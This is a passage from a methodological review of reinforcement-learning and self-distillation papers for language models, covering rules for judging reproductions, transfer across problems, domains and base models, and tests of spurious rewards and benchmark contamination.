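Amatya and colleagues' study of factuality methods, described earlier, is the most complete recent example of judging reproductions. The team reran each method in its original setting as far as the released material allowed. None of the five methods reproduced in full, and the reasons were quite different.

FLAME aims to make long answers more factual without making them less helpful. In the rerun, which used the substitute reward models and judge described earlier, FLAME beat the standard training pipeline by 2.6 points in factual precision on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Most of the 2.6 points came from the standard pipeline getting worse. FLAME gained only 0.3 points over supervised training alone, compared with 3.2 in the original. The helpfulness claim failed, since FLAME won 37.7% of comparisons with the standard pipeline instead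 of 51.2%. The substitutes may be responsible, but one training run is not enough to tell.

FactAlign's released checkpoint beat its starting model by 2.68 points (interval 1.28 to 4.15) on a score that combines the precision and number of supported claims. Retraining a smaller model for three rounds lowered the score by 2.64 points (interval 0.90 to 4.49), whereas the paper reports a gain of 24.8 points. The retraining left out the general preference data that the original mixes in. In the paper, a version trained without that data also lost 0.41 points, so the missing data is the most likely explanation.

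**KnowRL** rewards a correct answer with +2, a refusal with +1 and a wrong answer with −1. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, attempting an answer earns on average

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1,$$

which is less than the +1 for refusing whenever $p<2/3$. On hard questions the reward therefore favours refusal. This helps explain the collapse described earlier, in which refusals reached 97% to 100% at the released learning rate. The same happened with the paper's learning rate when the team skipped the first supervised stage.

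The released KnowRL checkpoint reproduced the published gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, compared with 1.92% to 4.56% in the paper. But this accuracy excludes questions the model refused to answer. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500, so the reproduced gain does not show that the model became better at answering questions.

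The team that reran FactGRPO trained a small adapter instead of the whole model, for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, on two GPUs instead of 40. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the paper, while the number of supported facts fell and the reward stayed almost flat. Before testing, the team had predicted a gain far below the published one. They said the run shows the limits of training with a tenth of the budget, not the limits of the method. The same untrained model scored 35.8% in the rerun and 25.9% in the paper, so the two groups were not measuring quite the same thing.

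**FAITH** is meant to make a model answer when it knows something and refuse when it doesn't. The team ran four of its five stages, because the data for the last one arrived too late. The reinforcement-learning stage raised precision by 0.33 points on average, compared with 1.20 for the matching version in the paper, and clearly improved it on only two of four datasets. This stage covered about a fifth of one pass through the data, roughly a tenth of the training the paper describes. The model almost never refused, although an earlier stage had classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown to it.

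The team also trained all five methods on one common model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No method substantially improved results on four shared benchmarks. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer because it had learned to reply in a few words. FactGRPO improved one combined score by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results show how the methods perform in a new setting with small training budgets, so they shouldn't be used to judge whether the original gains were real. The scores also depended on how they were measured. Switching judges changed up to a third of the labels on one benchmark, and checking claims against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points.

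### Rules for a verdict

Each claim in a paper should get its own verdict, because a paper can be right about accuracy and wrong about side effects. Before the final test, the reproducer writes down the published gain and the smallest gain that would still matter. Half the published gain is a reasonable default for the smallest gain. The verdict then depends on how the rerun's 95% interval, which should account for variation across training seeds, compares with these two numbers. The examples are for a published gain of 6 points.

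| Verdict | The rerun's interval for the gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Lies above zero and reaches the published gain | 4 to 7 |
| Partly reproduced | Lies above zero but stays below the published gain | 1 to 5 |
| Not reproduced | Includes zero or is negative, and stays below the smallest gain that matters | −1 to 2 |
| Untested | Includes zero and also gains large enough to matter | −4 to 8 |

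If the paper gives an interval for its gain, the rerun only has to reach the lower end of that interval. Selection often inflates published gains somewhat, so a rerun of even a sound method will probably show a slightly smaller gain.

Three conditions should be checked before using the table. The untrained model's score should match the published one, or the reproducer should be able to explain the difference. The metric has to measure what the paper claims, which KnowRL's accuracy metric does not. The rerun also needs every ingredient that the claim depends on, including the full length of training. If an ingredient is missing, a failed rerun doesn't test the original claim, but a successful one still counts because it suggests that the ingredient wasn't essential.

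Applied to the factuality study, these rules are more lenient than Amatya and colleagues' own marks in several places.

| Claim | Published | Rerun | Their mark | Verdict under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME is more factual than standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 | Reproduced | Partly reproduced, if an interval excluded zero |
| FLAME stays as helpful | 51.2% wins | 37.7% wins | Not reproduced | Untested, substitute reward models |
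| FactAlign's recipe improves the score | +24.8 | −2.6 | Not reproduced | Untested, missing training data |
| KnowRL raises SimpleQA accuracy | +2.6 | +3.7 | Reproduced | Number reproduced, but the metric ignores refusals |
| FactGRPO raises precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 | Not reproduced | Untested, 11% of the training |
| FAITH's reinforcement learning raises precision | +1.2 | +0.3 | Same direction, smaller | Untested, about a tenth of the training |

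A verdict of "untested" should not protect a method indefinitely. Each such verdict should specify what is missing, and the original developers are usually the ones who can supply it. The next step would be to finish the remaining 3,300 training steps for FactGRPO and to release the reward models for FLAME.

By the same rules, Wang and colleagues' SDPO runs are evidence against SDPO on long mathematical reasoning, but they do not test its published gains on science questions or coding.

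## Transfer to new problems and new domains

Gains from training on one task can transfer to new test cases for the training problems, such as another input for the same programming exercise. They can also transfer to new problems of the same kind or, further still, to new domains, such as tool use for a model trained on chemistry. Success at one of these levels is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, a model that has memorised a correct program will pass new test cases for it without being any better at programming.

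### Splitting LiveCodeBench by problem

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems and held back only test cases, so SDPO's original coding result does not measure transfer to new problems. Scores rose from 27.9% before training to 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO.

Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two equal sets, one for training and one for testing. They ran both methods for 200 steps with four seeds on two Qwen3 models and on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from another family. The table shows changes from the untrained model in percentage points.

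| Model | SDPO, training problems, tests used in training | SDPO, training problems, hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Between 76% and 91% of SDPO's gain carried over to hidden tests, but none carried over to new problems. The transfer to hidden tests makes sense because all the tests for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them is usually correct.

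The original comparison stopped at step 80, and the scores at that step show how the two studies fit together.

| Model at step 80 | SDPO, hidden tests (%) | GRPO, hidden tests (%) | SDPO, new problems (%) | GRPO, new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.0 | 41.8 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 48.5 | 36.2 | 25.2 | 32.7 |

SDPO outperforms GRPO on the problems used in training with all three models, as Hübotter and colleagues reported, but the same SDPO checkpoints do worse than GRPO on new problems. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other.

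GRPO also raised scores mostly on the training problems. With each Qwen3 model, it gained about 21 points on the hidden tests for those problems, four to six times its gain on new problems. Repetition probably explains much of this difference. With 32 questions per batch, 200 steps cover about 65 training problems nearly 100 times each, while the original run went through its 131 problems about 20 times.

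Adhinarta and colleagues argue that SDPO made the model memorise solutions. As evidence, they counted how many structurally different programs the model wrote in eight attempts at a training problem. Qwen3-14B wrote fewer after SDPO than after GRPO. GRPO also ended with the higher score on these problems, so SDPO's lower variety is more likely to reflect memorisation than the normal loss of variety when a model settles on a correct approach.

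The new-problem scores come from only about 65 problems. If a model's improvement varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of 2.5 points, which the spread across seeds doesn't include. GRPO's gain of 3.7 points amounts to between two and three problems. The three models were also tested on the same problems, so their results are not independent. The experiment is strong evidence that SDPO's large gains don't carry over, and that SDPO harmed Olmo. It is less certain that SDPO slightly harmed the Qwen3 models.

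### From one science subject to the others

Adhinarta and colleagues tested transfer to the most distant domains. They trained Qwen3-8B on either one science subject or tool use, then tested it on all five tasks. The table gives the average change on the four tasks the model did not train on.

| Trained on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | −7.1 | +1.2 |
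| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

The two methods ended with similar accuracy on the tasks they trained on, so GRPO did not avoid the damage by learning less.

The losses were uneven. After SDPO training on biology, accuracy on materials questions fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on biology and chemistry, where the untrained model was weakest, rose in six of the eight cases where the model trained on a different domain. Tool-use accuracy after physics training averaged 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points across seeds, so some runs must have ended near zero. A model that could no longer format tool calls correctly would score this low, even if it could still choose the right tool.

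Training on tool use is the exception, but not much of a success for SDPO. The 0.9-point gain has a standard deviation of 1.8 and combines gains in biology and chemistry with losses in materials and physics. The model also got worse at tool use itself.

Hübotter and colleagues had also checked for damage and found little. They tested their LiveCodeBench-trained models on instruction following, general knowledge and open-ended requests. The average over four scores was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO and 41.8% after GRPO. The LiveCodeBench runs used a tenth of the science runs' learning rate and stopped after 80 steps. Their result and the MIT table can therefore both be right if the damage depends on the training data and on how far training moves the model.

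Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind STEPS, found more mixed results in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use or coding and tested each model on ten benchmarks. Each cell below gives the change with SDPO and a frozen teacher, then the change with GRPO.

| Trained on | AIME | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
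| Mathematics | +23.7 / +12.0 | +1.8 / +6.2 | −4.2 / −0.1 | −7.1 / −0.8 |
| Science | +22.9 / +2.3 | +5.2 / −0.8 | −1.3 / −0.4 | +8.2 / +5.8 |
| Tool use | +15.0 / +5.8 | +11.8 / +1.0 | −2.2 / −0.7 | +4.9 / −4.3 |
| Coding | +16.9 / +0.8 | +13.4 / +0.1 | −2.7 / −0.3 | +1.0 / +0.3 |

SDPO often gained more outside its training domain than GRPO did. But the 15-point gain on AIME after training on tool use probably came from a general change in how the model answers, such as finishing within the token limit more often, because practice in calling tools can hardly teach that much mathematics. The same may be true of LiveCodeBench, where training on tool use helped almost as much as training on code.

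GPQA scores fell after every SDPO run. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the most vulnerable benchmarks are moderately distant from the training data, close enough for training to affect scores but too different for it to improve them. They measured distance by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Their explanation is plausible, but a pattern across ten benchmarks could have other explanations, and theirs needs to be tested on benchmarks chosen in advance.

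SDPO's performance also deteriorated as the team trained on all four domains in sequence. Its mathematics score fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% after the last, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

### Why distillation can move a model further

The team's theoretical argument starts from the smallest change that would make a model more accurate. Suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and training should raise this to $\alpha$. The closest distribution to the original multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $\alpha/p$ and of every wrong answer by $(1-\alpha)/(1-p)$. Its KL divergence from the original model is

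$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

For a rise from 25% to 75%, this divergence is 0.55. A teacher that has seen one particular solution may instead favour correct answers in that solution's style. If a tenth of the model's correct answers had this style before training, and all of the teacher's do, the divergence increases by $0.75\log 10=1.73$ to 2.28, about four times as large for the same success rate.

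Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that the extra movement can never be negative, and that it is zero only if the teacher treats all correct answers evenly. Consistent with this, they found that SDPO changed the weights and the answers more than GRPO did. However, the theorem compares SDPO's target with the best possible policy, and GRPO may not reach that policy either. The claim that larger movement leads to more forgetting rests on earlier experiments.

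If the damage comes from the weights changing too much during training, undoing part of the change should help. Averaging the mathematics-trained weights with the original ones raised GPQA from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original model's 62.9%. A second version halved the change and kept only its 16 strongest directions in each weight matrix. It recovered five of the seven points lost on logic puzzles and retained 17.5 of the 23.7 points gained on AIME. Both methods require only the two sets of weights and no further training.

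### Fewer expressions of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, propose a more specific cause. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they reconsider a step. A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives such words low probability. The student learns to leave them out, even though it won't be given the solutions to new problems.

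They first tested whether the teacher's prompt has this effect. On 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could solve only some of the time, they gave the model different amounts of help and counted how often ten markers of doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in its answers. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the markers also became rarer relative to answer length.

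| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Correct solution without its thinking section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer that the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its thinking section | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

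The short solution in the second row raised accuracy to 78%, but the model's output still showed nearly as much doubt as it did without help. The doubt mostly disappeared when the prompt contained a complete line of reasoning to follow.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the change in style does harm by fine-tuning the model on either 800 correct answers written without help or 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. The first set lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. The second lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. Correct training answers therefore don't guarantee a better model. But the second set's answers were also about a sixth as long as the first set's, so accuracy may have fallen because the model learned to stop early, and the lack of expressed doubt may have been only a side effect.

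*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by members of the same team, tried to isolate the effect of expressing doubt by fine-tuning two models on their own correct reasoning with the expressions of doubt suppressed. On AIME 2024, one model fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and the other from 16.7% to 3.3%. This is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, so one model went from four correct answers to two and the other from five to one.

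SDPO showed the predicted pattern on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of mathematics problems. Training with full solutions lowered the DeepSeek model's score by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, and its answers contained far fewer doubt markers. Removing the thinking section from the teacher's solution made the drops smaller but did not eliminate them. GRPO raised the two scores by one to two points. Updating the teacher along with the student made SDPO's results worse, perhaps because the teacher picked up the student's growing confidence.

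To test causation, Kim and colleagues returned to GRPO and changed only the advantage of the ten markers. Wherever a marker appeared, they replaced its advantage $A_t$ with $\min(A_t,-0.5)$, so training made it less likely even in a correct answer. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This supports the explanation better than the fine-tuning results do, but it cannot fully establish that suppressing doubt caused the drop, since penalising any ten common words might hurt a model. A control run that penalised neutral words of similar frequency would measure that effect.

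Hübotter and colleagues had observed the same change in style and considered it an advantage. On one chemistry question, a GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that whether the change helps depends on how varied the training problems are. The 2,400 chemistry questions come in only six types, so a model that knows the procedure for each type has little need to reconsider.

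They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, GRPO's scores rose with the number of training problems, while SDPO lowered scores most when trained on the fewest. This fits the LiveCodeBench split, where SDPO learned about 65 problems well and did not improve on others. However, SDPO stayed below the untrained model even with all 14,000 problems, so more variety alone did not prevent the decline.

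Some results fit the suppressed-doubt explanation less well. In *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO greatly improved mathematics performance, but by default its loss covered only the answer and skipped the chain of thought before it. Including the chain of thought hurt the mathematics and science runs. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' view that distilling long reasoning is risky, but answers in the mathematics run became longer rather than shorter. OPSD also shows its teacher a solution, yet it slightly improved Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics in the MIT runs. Suppressed doubt is probably one cause of SDPO's failures in long mathematical reasoning. The evidence is weaker for the science subjects and LiveCodeBench, where memorisation or a damaged answer format could produce the same drops in performance.

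### Coding agents on new benchmarks

Reinforcement learning without self-distillation can transfer well. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks in which it acted as an agent, editing software or completing jobs in a terminal. Its reward was the share of required checks that passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. An agent gets its tools and prompts from a program called a harness, and two of the test harnesses were new to the model.

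| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | New harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | Revision of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | New harness, builds lasting hours |

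This is good evidence for transfer to new problems. The team checked its training data for overlap with the benchmarks, chose the final checkpoint in advance and tuned nothing on the test scores. Four of the benchmarks came out after the team had collected that data, and the pooled gain on those four is statistically significant ($p=0.004$).

The evidence for transfer between harnesses is weaker. On SWE-Marathon, the number of solved tasks rose from one to five. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the starting score came from an outside evaluator, and such scores can differ from a team's own by several points. For example, the public DeepSWE score was 31.0%, while Mehta and colleagues measured 26.5% for the same model. The study also consists of a single training run by employees of Surge AI, the company that built the tasks.

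They attribute the transfer to better working habits. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model attached two functions to the wrong object and failed 16 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137. Checking every requirement is useful in almost any software project, so it makes sense that the habit would carry over. However, the examples come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they were bound to show improvement.

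Transfer was less even in a follow-up, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter on each of five kinds of task. These are the results for the adapter trained on software engineering.

| Test | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2, a harness used in training | +5.2 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, same harness | −0.5 | −2.7 to 1.8 |
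| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harness used in training | +6.3 | 2.4 to 10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, another harness | +1.6 | −2.2 to 5.4 |
| New code repositories, full reasoning effort | +2.4 | −0.2 to 5.1 |
| New code repositories, the reasoning effort used in training | +8.6 | 6.4 to 10.8 |

The gain did not transfer to SWE-bench Verified, even though it shares SWE-bench Pro V2's format and harness. The intervals for the two benchmarks don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. The effect of changing the harness is less clear, because the interval for the difference between the two Terminal-Bench gains runs from about −1 to +10 points, assuming their errors are independent.

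The adapter trained on questions about PDF documents transferred to a more distant domain. It had never used an API, a programming interface to outside services, yet it gained 8.0 points (5.2 to 11.0) on AutomationBench, which tests office work through such interfaces. It looked for the relevant data more often. Among tasks that included a spreadsheet, the share in which the model never opened a spreadsheet or file store fell from 27.5% to 11.7%. However, it broke at least one of a task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%, while the adapter trained on tool use broke rules less often than before.

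### From one programming language to another

In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found little transfer between programming languages, even though competition problems have the same solution in any language. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to solve Codeforces problems in one language, then asked for solutions in another. Training in Go, PHP or Ruby steadily raised accuracy in that language. When the model trained in one of ten other languages, accuracy in these three rose little on average and sometimes fell. Averaging over ten source languages could hide a few pairs that do transfer.

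Wu and colleagues suspected that the starting model caused the poor transfer, because code files rarely contain the same program in two languages. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on parallel programs, which solve the same problem in eight languages. They fine-tuned a comparison model on as many problems, programs and languages, but with each problem solved in only one language. The model fine-tuned on parallel programs transferred better to Go, PHP and Ruby, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning programs. So the poor transfer was not inherent to the reinforcement-learning method. A reproducer who gets a gain in Python but not in Go may need to change the model's earlier training before concluding that the loss function is at fault.

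### What makes a transfer test informative

The split between training and test problems has to match the claim being tested. For a claim about new problems, the safest test set consists of problems published after the training data. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), which proposes another self-distillation method, trains on 478 problems from earlier LiveCodeBench releases and tests on a separate set. Its baselines include GRPO and SDPO. Using a split of this size would also show whether SDPO's failure on new problems depends on seeing the same 65 problems so often.

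An evaluation on a new domain tests transfer only if the model first improved in its training domain. In *Denser ≠ Better*, GRPO gained only 1.5 points on the coding task used for training, so its 0.1-point gain on LiveCodeBench is almost no evidence about transfer. The size of a transfer gain is easier to judge beside the gain from training directly on the target domain. On AutomationBench, the adapter trained on tool use gained 12.7 points and the document adapter gained 8.0, about 60% as much.

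Counting unfinished and badly formatted answers shows whether training made a model lose knowledge or merely stop producing answers the grader can read. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* includes a model fine-tuned on correct answers from the same rollouts, to check whether self-distillation adds anything beyond extra correct answers. Training on an unrelated task is another useful control. If practice with tool calls raises AIME scores as much as practice with mathematics does, the gain isn't evidence that the model improved at mathematics.

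Each target domain needs its own score because an average can hide a collapse in one of them. The untrained model's score also needs room to fall as well as rise, since a model that already scores near chance cannot show forgetting. The test needs enough problems to detect small changes. With the 20-point spread between problems assumed earlier, 65 problems give a 95% interval of about ±5 points, which is wider than most gains on new problems in this literature. With 500 problems, the interval is about ±1.8 points.

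## Transfer to other base models

A method can also fail to transfer when only the base model changes. In the STEPS study, Wang and colleagues trained two non-Qwen models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. SDPO narrowly beat GRPO on Llama but fell far below it on SmolLM3. The published averages for these two models leave out AIME 2025, so the Qwen3 averages below cover the same four benchmarks.

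| Base model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | SDPO (%) | SDPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.00 | 28.65 | 29.63 | +0.98 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 66.55 | 69.45 | 50.48 | −18.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.71 | 63.41 | 44.16 | −19.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.82 | 81.20 | 69.74 | −11.46 |

Wang and colleagues searched for good SDPO settings only on Qwen3, then reused them for the other two families, including the learning rate of $10^{-5}$. SmolLM3's collapse could therefore mean that SDPO doesn't suit the model, or only that these settings don't. SDPO's small lead on Llama is just as uncertain, because a better learning rate for GRPO might reverse it. Under one configuration, SDPO's effect depends heavily on the base model, but the results don't show which method is better for each family after tuning.

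The Llama run also makes a major bug in the implementation unlikely, because SDPO raised Llama's average by 7.6 points.

### Why base models respond differently

The same training problems give different models different amounts of signal. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes eight rollouts. GRPO gets a learning signal only if the eight include both successes and failures, which happens with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. SDPO's teacher has a correct rollout to work from if at least one succeeds, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^8$.

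| Chance of solving the problem | Groups that teach GRPO something | Groups with a solution for SDPO's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 33.7% | Nearly 100% |

SDPO may have hurt the stronger models partly because it keeps training them to match the teacher on every rollout, even on problems they nearly always solve. GRPO mostly stops changing the weights on such problems. Before this training, SmolLM3 and both Qwen3 models scored above 90% on MATH-500, while Llama scored 43.7%. Comparing the models' success rates on the training problems would test this explanation.

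Earlier post-training also affects transfer. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, which Llama-3.2 doesn't normally do. If self-distillation does harm by making a model reconsider its reasoning less often, as Kim and colleagues argue, it would harm Llama less because Llama did less of this to begin with. Long answers are also more likely to reach the token limit, so a limit that suits Llama could cut off most of Qwen3's answers.

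Part of Llama's gain probably comes from answer format. Before training, Llama scored 16.8% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its answers were probably unfinished or in a format the grader couldn't read. GRPO raised the score to 26.3% and SDPO to 27.4%, about the level of guessing. This benchmark accounts for roughly a third of each method's average gain on Llama.

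### Does SDPO need a larger model?

SDPO also needs a model that can use the extra information in the teacher's prompt. Hübotter and colleagues expected this ability to grow with model size, and compared SDPO with GRPO on LiveCodeBench across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. SDPO's lead was slight on the small models and reached 7.6 points on the largest. In the older Qwen2.5-Instruct family, SDPO beat GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model but did worse on the 1.5-billion one. The paper also reports a tie on "Qwen2.5-8B", a size that Qwen never released, so this is probably a typo for the 3-billion model.

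For weak models, Hübotter and colleagues tried combining GRPO's advantages, weighted 0.9, with SDPO's, weighted 0.1. The mixture clearly beat SDPO on the 0.6-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse than SDPO on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Before training a new model, a reproducer can measure how well it uses context. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems without added context and 42.5% when the prompt included feedback and, if it had one, one of its own correct solutions. If the gap is close to zero for another model, the model has little to learn from its teacher. A large gap is less informative, because the teacher may simply be copying the solution.

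Hübotter and colleagues called for tests on models stronger than Qwen3-8B. Published comparisons of SDPO with GRPO appear to stop at 14 billion parameters, and they don't show SDPO's lead growing further. In Adhinarta and colleagues' coding runs, SDPO's early lead on the training problems was 2.9 points with Qwen3-8B and 1.2 with Qwen3-14B, a difference that could easily be noise. In the STEPS mathematics runs, SDPO harmed both Qwen3 models, though it harmed the larger one less.

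Size can't be the only factor, because results also differ between models of similar size. SDPO harmed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's performance on new coding problems far more than Qwen3-8B's. On science and tool use, however, Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's lead over GRPO was larger with Olmo (4.9 points after five hours) than with Qwen3-8B (1.7). Nearly all of the lead with Olmo comes from Chemistry, where SDPO led by 23.3 points, compared with 6.4 with Qwen3-8B. On the other four tasks, the average lead is under half a point with either model.

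### Random rewards that helped Qwen

Experiments with uninformative rewards provide the strongest warning against testing on only one model family. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported the random-reward result discussed earlier, used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. It replaced the correct reward with several substitutes, including a coin toss and a reward for matching a known wrong answer.

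On MATH-500, rewarding wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 24.1 points, compared with 21.4 points for the coin-toss reward. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the substitute rewards often left Llama models' scores unchanged or lower. Shao and colleagues then tested two published methods that need few or no correct labels, including the single-example training described earlier. Both improved Qwen models but often made no difference to the others.

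Their explanation is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code that is never executed, which it did in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. Prompts and rewards that directly encouraged code also raised accuracy.

The published figures limit how much a change in this habit alone can explain. If accuracy within each type of answer stayed the same, moving to code in every answer would raise the total from

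$$0.65\times60.9+0.35\times28.0=49.4$$

to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. That is about half of the gain from random rewards. The rest has to come from better results within each type, for example because more answers are complete and correctly formatted.

Random rewards don't depend on whether the model writes code, so something else must favour the habit. In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, a token's advantage is positive as often as negative, so the updates to its probability cancel on average while the probability ratio stays within the clipping range. Above that range, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability and leaves those that lower it. Below the range, it does the reverse. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that starts with a probability above $1/1.2\approx0.83$ can't reach the upper bound, because its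 probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping can therefore only bias its probability upward, so training favours choices the model already makes confidently. Clipping, and therefore this bias, occurs only with several optimiser steps per batch.

### Testing Qwen2.5 for memorised benchmarks

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the *Parallel-SFT* team) attribute the same gains to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. They gave each model the first part of a problem and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the share of problems each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text.

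| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the same truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can't normally solve a problem without seeing the whole question, so this is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. MinervaMath is older than Qwen2.5 but shows almost no contamination, so a benchmark's age is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen it.

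Wu and colleagues then built a dataset that no model could have memorised. RandomCalculation consists of randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of one length and validated on 300 others, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step ones. Exact answers to such long decimals are rare, so the correct reward gives partial credit:

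$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,1)-\tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the right one. An answer of 198 to a problem whose answer is 200 earns 0.495.

Correct rewards steadily improved performance, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

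Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it has memorised. They also find that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 comes from adapting to the chat template, because the untrained model scores far higher without the template. This fits Chandak and colleagues' criticism of the low starting scores.

### Where the explanations differ

Both teams think clipping strengthens confident choices, but they disagree about whether those choices are a general habit of writing code or memorised answers to particular problems. If the code explanation is right, gains should appear on any problem where writing code helps, even a new one, whereas under the contamination explanation they should appear only on problems in the model's training data.

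Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of all their models, support the contamination explanation. Format, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 rewards other than the correct one changed it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

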